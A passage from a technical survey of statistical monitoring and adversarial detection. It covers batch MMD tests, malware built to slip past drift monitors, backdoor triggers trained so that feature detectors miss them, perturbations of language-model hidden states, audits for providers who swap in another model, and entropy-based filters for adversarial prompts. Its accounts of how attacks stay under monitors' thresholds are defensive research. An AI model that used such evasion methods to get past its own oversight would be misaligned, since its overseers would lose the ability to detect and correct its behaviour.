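The theorem leaves open whether robust detection is possible. It also leaves detection some advantage, because a detector can tolerate changes twice as large as the equivalent classifier can. The search is far too slow to run on a real neural network, and if extra computation could make classifiers much more robust, a good detector would not imply anything surprising. Tramèr argues this is unlikely with current methods, because a lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computation does,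 and the construction needs no more data than the detector.

The proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure of an adversarial patch (a small altered region of an image) does not. The theorem also covers only single inputs, so it does not account for the information available to a monitor that examines a batch or a history of queries.

### Testing a batch of inputs

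*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) compared batches of altered inputs with normal data using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Gaussian kernel and a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows the smallest batch size tested at which the test raised an alarm in all 200 trials, when every input in the batch was adversarial.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Android apps | Medical samples |
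|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step, changing every feature | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Changes to a few influential features | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Attack on a linear classifier | 10 | 10 | Not tested |
| Attack on a decision tree | Over 500 | 50 | 50 |

The attack on the decision tree changed only about one pixel per digit, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) of the altered digits was no higher than that of normal ones.

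A batch test cannot identify which inputs are adversarial, because its statistic averages over many pairs of inputs and no single input contributes much. In the two-value example from the first section, a long record can show almost conclusively that there is an attack, but any one A in it is only twice as likely under attack as in normal operation.

Mixing adversarial inputs with normal ones also weakens the test. If a fraction ρ of a batch of n inputs is adversarial, the squared MMD falls by a factor of ρ², while its random variation shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The defender therefore needs about 1/ρ² times as many inputs. A test that needs 50 inputs when all of them are adversarial would need about 5,000 when one in ten is. An attacker who wants to stay hidden in n inputs can alter a number proportional to √n, the same square-root law that applies to hidden radio transmission.

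Grosse and colleagues added an extra output to the classifier and trained it to recognise individual adversarial examples. The classifier caught over 80% of them on two of the three data sets. They acknowledge that later attacks based on optimisation defeated their approach, although these attacks needed more computation.

Researchers have since improved the batch test by comparing features from inside the classifier, as Gao and colleagues did. Even so, *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent MMD test of this type detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and only 59% of batches of 20. The paper attributes the missed batches to MMD being sensitive to shifts in the average features, while adversarial images often differ more in the spread of their features.

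Their own test therefore measures spread directly, comparing the spread of the recent images with that of the normal ones. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity of two different images in it. A second statistic measures how the features vary when the defender adds random noise to each image. Adversarial images tend to lie near a boundary between classes, so their features respond less stably. The combined test detected almost every batch of 10 when the attack changed each pixel by up to 4 levels out of 255. Zhou and colleagues also report that it withstood an attack designed to evade it.

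A batch test responds to any difference in distribution, so a harmless change in the images users submit can trigger it. Batching also causes delay. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) suggests queuing single inputs until there are enough to test, and using smaller batches when inputs arrive slowly. The defender then has to choose between making users wait and answering before the test has run.

### Malware that avoids drift alarms

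Harmless change is especially common in malware detection, because both malware and ordinary software keep evolving. Operators use drift monitors, which compare a classifier's recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones, to tell when the classifier is becoming outdated. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, asked whether an attacker could get malware past a classifier without setting off such a monitor.

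They used a public data set of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs, each described by 2,381 numerical features. Their classifier was a neural network with over 95% accuracy. The attacker knew the network and could change each standardised feature by at most a budget δ. The attack minimised

(loss for the label "harmless") + α · R,

where R was one of three penalties for changing the features. The first was a KL divergence between a program's original and altered features, after dividing each list by its sum. The second was the Euclidean distance between the two lists, and the third was the MMD between batches of original and altered malware. Only the MMD penalty compares distributions over many programs. The KL penalty is not even a true divergence, because standardised features can be negative and so cannot serve as probabilities.

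Acharya and Zhang then measured how much the classifier's outputs for the altered malware differed from its outputs for the originals. The next table gives results for a very small budget of 0.0005, with α = 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

| Penalty | Malware classified as harmless | JSD of outputs (bits) | KS statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
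| None | 3.10% | 0.00045 | 0.018 |
| KL | 3.09% | 0.00039 | 0.016 |
| Distance | 3.09% | 0.00015 | 0.012 |
| MMD, linear or Gaussian kernel | 3.71% | 0.012 | 0.087 |

(The JSD values here are the squares of the published ones. The published values agree with the paper's other drift measures only if they are square roots of the divergence.)

The distance penalty reduced drift the most, and the MMD penalty increased it. An ideal monitor that sees independent outputs would need at most about 15,000 of them to recognise the unpenalised attack with a 1% error rate, according to Richter and colleagues' bound. This upper limit is about 43,000 outputs with the distance penalty and 550 with the MMD penalty.

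But the attacks at this budget achieved very little. The 3% success rate includes all malware classified as harmless, even programs the classifier would have missed without an attack. Those programs could account for most of the 3%.

Larger budgets raised both success and drift. The following table gives the success rate, with the average population stability index (PSI) in brackets. PSI is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between two sets of binned values.

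| Budget δ | No penalty | KL | Distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3.1% (0.10) | 2.9% (0.09) | 2.6% (0.05) | 3.1% (0.10) |
| 0.05 | 22% (0.33) | 18% (0.25) | 2.9% (0.07) | 17% (0.22) |
| 0.1 | 72% (0.51) | 53% (0.38) | 3.1% (0.08) | 58% (0.30) |
| 0.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 3.5% (0.09) | 95% (0.33) |

The table suggests that the distance penalty, which Acharya and Zhang call the most promising, reduces drift mainly by preventing the attack from working. For an attacker who wants results, the MMD penalty looks best. At a PSI of about 0.33, it let 95% of the malware through, compared with 22% for an attack without a penalty. The comparison is incomplete, because a weight of 1 does not mean the same thing for different penalties. A smaller weight on distance might have produced a better compromise.

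The paper describes the average PSI as a measure of the classifier's outputs, but the values seem too small for that. Raising the share of malware classified as harmless from 3% to 72% would by itself give a PSI of about 3, if the bins separated the two decisions. The average may instead describe the input features.

No penalty could hide a successful attack from a monitor that compared the classifier's outputs for altered malware with those for the originals. If an attack changes the classifier's decision on a further 69% of malware, the total variation distance between the two sets of outputs is at least 0.69. A real monitor cannot make this comparison, because it receives the outputs for all programs together, without labels showing which are malicious. If 5% of the programs are malware, the same attack reduces the share that the classifier flags by about 3.5 percentage points, which an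 operator might attribute to less malware arriving that week.

The attack also changed lists of features rather than working programs. A real attacker would need a file with those features that still runs and does its damage, which could rule out many of the changes.

### Backdoor triggers

An attacker who controls a model's training can make its internal features similar for adversarial and normal inputs. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. *DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) trained an image model with a penalty that included the JSD between its internal features for images with and without the trigger. The attack succeeded 93% to nearly 100% of the time, and a detector of unusual features did no better than guessing. The JSD term's contribution is unclear. Removing it along with a related penalty on means and variances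 changed the success rate only from 99.7% to 99.5%, and the reported comparison does not include detection rates without the JSD term.

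## Language models: hidden states that move while outputs stay the same

A language model's internal state can change a great deal while its output barely changes. In an image model, by contrast, a backdoor trigger can change the output while leaving the distribution of internal features almost unchanged.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a vector, called a hidden state, and updates this vector through a series of layers. The output layer turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the probabilities are computed from the hidden states, a monitor that receives only the probabilities may have less evidence of a disturbance than one that receives the hidden states.

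### Directions with little effect on the output

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and the only possible next tokens are "yes" and "no". The output layer uses only h₁ and gives "yes" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−h₁)). The states (1, 0) and (1, 100) then both give "yes" a probability of 73%, so the output divergence between them is zero even though they are far apart. Movement along h₂ is the counterpart of zero dynamics in a control system.

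If the output layer instead uses h₁ + 0.01h₂, moving along h₂ alone changes the output slightly. Raising h₂ from 0 to 10 produces a KL divergence of only 0.001 nats, while raising h₁ by the same amount produces 2.4. Changes in h₁ are also harder to detect when "yes" is already almost certain. Raising h₁ from 1 to 2 produces 0.08 nats, but raising it from 11 to 12 produces only 0.000006.

Two separately trained models can also have similar outputs and different hidden states. It was already known that if two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their final states and output layers use every dimension, an invertible linear transformation turns one model's states into the other's. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between their outputs does not guarantee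 this.

The output layer has a vector for each token, and a token's logit is the dot product of this vector and the final hidden state. Their proof takes two models that have the same set of output vectors but assign them to different tokens. Each model's states point towards the right token's vector. As the vectors grow longer, both models put nearly all the probability on the same token, and the KL divergence tends to zero. The states don't change, and no linear transformation relates one model's states to the other's. According to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), closeness in logits does limit how much the states can differ.

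### Removing and disturbing parts of a hidden state

For a small change δ to a hidden state, the output divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. The approximation fails for large changes. In the two-number example, it predicts 9.8 nats for raising h₁ by 10, four times the true value.

In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) estimated the 128 most sensitive directions at a middle layer of several models. Bell then either kept only those directions or removed them, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in next-token probabilities.

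| Model (size of hidden state) | Median KL, keeping only the 128 directions (nats) | Median KL, removing them (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (768) | 2.97 | 5.85 |
| GPT-2 XL (1,600) | 4.26 | 7.01 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B (2,048) | 3.05 | 0.006 |
| Mistral-7B (4,096) | 5.29 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-14B (5,120) | 10.54 | 0.20 |

Most of GPT-2 Small's predictions changed either way. After the removal, its most likely next token stayed the same only 10% of the time. In the newer models, removing the supposedly sensitive directions had little effect. Bell also swapped parts of Mistral-7B's hidden states between 25 pairs of texts. Replacing the 128 directions with those from another text changed the output by only 0.03 nats, while replacing the rest of the hidden state changed it by 5.91 nats and brought it close to the other text's prediction.

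Bell suggests that the later layers of newer models can compensate for the missing directions. A simpler explanation for the larger models is that the 128 directions, which Bell estimated from only 200 texts, were not the most sensitive ones. In a check on Mistral-7B, directions chosen this way accounted for 99% of the measured sensitivity on the texts used to find them, but only 7% on new texts. Random directions would account for about 3%.

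Bell's noise experiments fit this explanation. Adding weak random noise to every direction in Mistral-7B had an effect of 0.119 nats, and leaving out the 128 directions reduced this only to 0.114. If those directions had accounted for 99% of the sensitivity, leaving them out should have removed nearly all the effect. Noise confined to directions in which texts differ a lot but the output responds little had an effect of just 0.003 nats, although the total amount of noise differed. The explanation is less convincing for TinyLlama, where Bell used 2,000 texts.

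### Why noise gives little privacy

Bell wanted to know whether noise could protect hidden states that a company stores or transmits, since these can reveal the user's text. A trained decoder recovered the exact text of 94% of 32-token passages from GPT-2 Small's hidden states for all the tokens. The defender wants noise that hides the text but preserves the model's predictions.

An attacker tried to identify the text behind a noisy Mistral-7B hidden state by comparing the state with 500 candidates. At a penalty of about 7 nats, the attacker found the right text 93–95% of the time under ordinary noise and 7% of the time when the noise was in specially chosen directions. But an attacker who knew those directions could ignore them and succeeded every time.

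Bell tested 1,536 combinations of noise, model and layer. None kept the most likely next token unchanged at least half the time while limiting the best attack to a success rate of 50%. One type of noise kept the attack success rate to 0.1% or less at all 32 model-layer combinations tested, but it changed the outputs by about 9 to 16 nats, which made them useless. Bell concludes that Gaussian noise is not enough and that developers would have to redesign the model. A redesigned model offered a better compromise but was worse at predicting text.

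A short calculation shows part of the difficulty. In units where a change of length r in the hidden state changes the output by r²/2 nats, noise that changes the output by 1 nat has a total variance of 2. If the state has 4,096 dimensions, the noise variance in some direction is at most 2/4,096. A change of length 0.1 in that direction changes the output by only 0.005 nats, so an observer who sees one output token can correctly tell whether the change happened at most 52.5% of the time. But the change is at least 4.5 standard deviations of the noise, so an observer who sees the noisy state is right about 99% of the time. Real texts need not differ in this worst direction, so the calculation alone does not explain Bell's results.

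### Matching a control on divergence

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the hidden states of eight models and asked each model whether its computation had changed. To measure how much an alteration changed the model's output, Ferrara ran the same text through the model with and without the alteration and averaged the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two next-token distributions across positions. Using the same text prevents an early difference in word choice from changing the rest of the text.

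Each model also received a random disturbance as a control. Previous studies had given such controls the same vector length as the intervention. But a random direction in a large space usually has little overlap with the directions that affect the output. Suppose the output depends on only one of 4,096 directions, and the intervention lies along it. A random vector of the same length has on average 1/4,096 of its squared length in that direction, so it needs to be about 64 times as long to have a similar effect. If a model reported the intervention more often than a control of equal length, the intervention's greater effect on the output might explain the difference.

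Ferrara therefore adjusted the length of the random vector until its mean JSD matched that of the intervention. The control's JSD was within about 1% of the target for Qwen2.5-7B but 40% too high for Mistral-7B. The controls for the other six models were matched only on length. One random vector generally cannot match both length and divergence, so ruling out both explanations requires two controls.

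Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B could not report the interventions. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, their answers had an AUC of 50.07%, where guessing gives 50%.

### What an average can hide

Ferrara's method defines both the mean and the maximum Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) across positions in a text. If a disturbance completely changes the prediction at one position in 1,000 and leaves the others unchanged, the mean is 0.001 bits but the maximum is 1 bit. The maximum is better at revealing a single decisive change, such as "approve" becoming "reject", but it doesn't measure how often such changes occur, and it tends to rise with the length of the text.

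Readers also need the number of tokens to interpret the average, because KL divergence adds up over a generated text as it does over the steps of a control process.

Averages over prompts raise the same problem. Bell made 12 small edits to prompts for GPT-2 Small, such as changing the capitalisation or replacing one word. The mean KL was 0.30 nats but the median was only 0.09, because capitalising the words of one prompt produced 1.82 nats, half of the total. If a disturbance affects only one prompt in 1,000, a test of 100 random prompts has a 90% chance of missing it.

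The result can also depend on how the researcher obtains the probabilities. Applying the output layer directly to a middle-layer state skips the later layers, which might amplify or correct a disturbance. Bell found that this shortcut can reverse the ranking of which directions matter most. Running the full model produces the output a user would receive.

### Testing whether a provider has changed the model

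Customers who pay for a particular language model usually receive only text, so a provider could secretly substitute a cheaper model. Model equality testing compares the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes the method as a maximum mean discrepancy test whose kernel counts matching characters or tokens. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the services offering Llama models deviated from the reference version.

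This test can miss small changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it in constructed cases where a provider serves a version of the model with less precise weights. For smaller models, the detection rate was below 20% and usually close to the 5% false-alarm rate. Differences in the software running a model could also produce false results. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on three unofficial providers and found that one provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official models. It cautions that passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

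*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead ranks each of the provider's answers against many from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

Honest providers also change the distribution of answers by choosing different sampling temperatures, penalties for repetition or standing instructions. The baseline is therefore a set of distributions, and a threshold that avoids false alarms for all of them can make a test very weak. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by looking for a few unusual answers instead of a shift in the average. It scores each answer with

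z = Σ(s − H)/√(Σσ²),

summed over the tokens. Here s is the negative log-probability of a token under the advertised model, and H and σ² are its expected value and variance. The test chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero, which absorbs changes that affect every answer. It then counts answers with a score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than any honest configuration would normally produce.

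Across 26 services believed to be honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. The next table shows how often the test detected a provider who substituted another model in 10% of 200 requests.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous version, developer's own service | 42% | 0% |
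| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |

When calibrated to the same honest configurations, model equality testing and the rank test detected none of the substitutions by the previous Qwen version or the smaller Gemma model. Both tests were tried only on short answers. The 0% in the table is a real blind spot, because doubling the number of requests did not help and substituting 25% of answers raised the detection rate only to 7%.

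### Filtering improbable input text

Some defences check users' prompts for improbable text by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short unusual passage. Suppose 20 tokens in a prompt of 100 have negative log-probabilities one standard deviation above normal. If the tokens' values are independent, the average of all 100 rises by 2 standard errors, but the average of those 20 rises by 4.5 of its own standard errors.

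*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) applies a CUSUM test to the entropy of the model's next-token distribution. The operator's fixed instructions provide the normal entropy level. The test does not require the length of the unusual passage in advance.

The researchers tested the CUSUM test on 1,012 ordinary prompts and 1,012 with adversarial text at the end. On LLaMA-2-7B, it had an AUC of 88%, compared with 46% for perplexity. Perplexity did badly partly because the researchers had chosen ordinary prompts with perplexities similar to those of the more fluent attacks. A fairer comparison is with the highest average over a short window. On F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, the CUSUM test scored 0.82 and the best window scored 0.74.

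Fluent text remains a problem for perplexity filters: in *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), one raised no alarms across 3,000 records.

### Monitoring hidden states

Ferrara also trained linear classifiers to recognise altered hidden states and tested them on 48 held-out examples, half of them altered. At the altered layer, the classifiers were right 95.8% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% for Mistral-7B. At the deeper layers tested, they made no errors, though with so few examples the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. Later layers can make existing evidence easier for a linear classifier to use without adding any, so the improvement is consistent with the data-processing inequality.

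These monitors had labelled examples of the intervention they were looking for. The interventions Ferrara used to calibrate the controls at this layer also clearly changed the output, with a mean JSD of at least 0.23 bits in Qwen2.5-7B. A harder test would use unfamiliar disturbances that barely change the output, since a monitor on the hidden states could have the greatest advantage in those cases.
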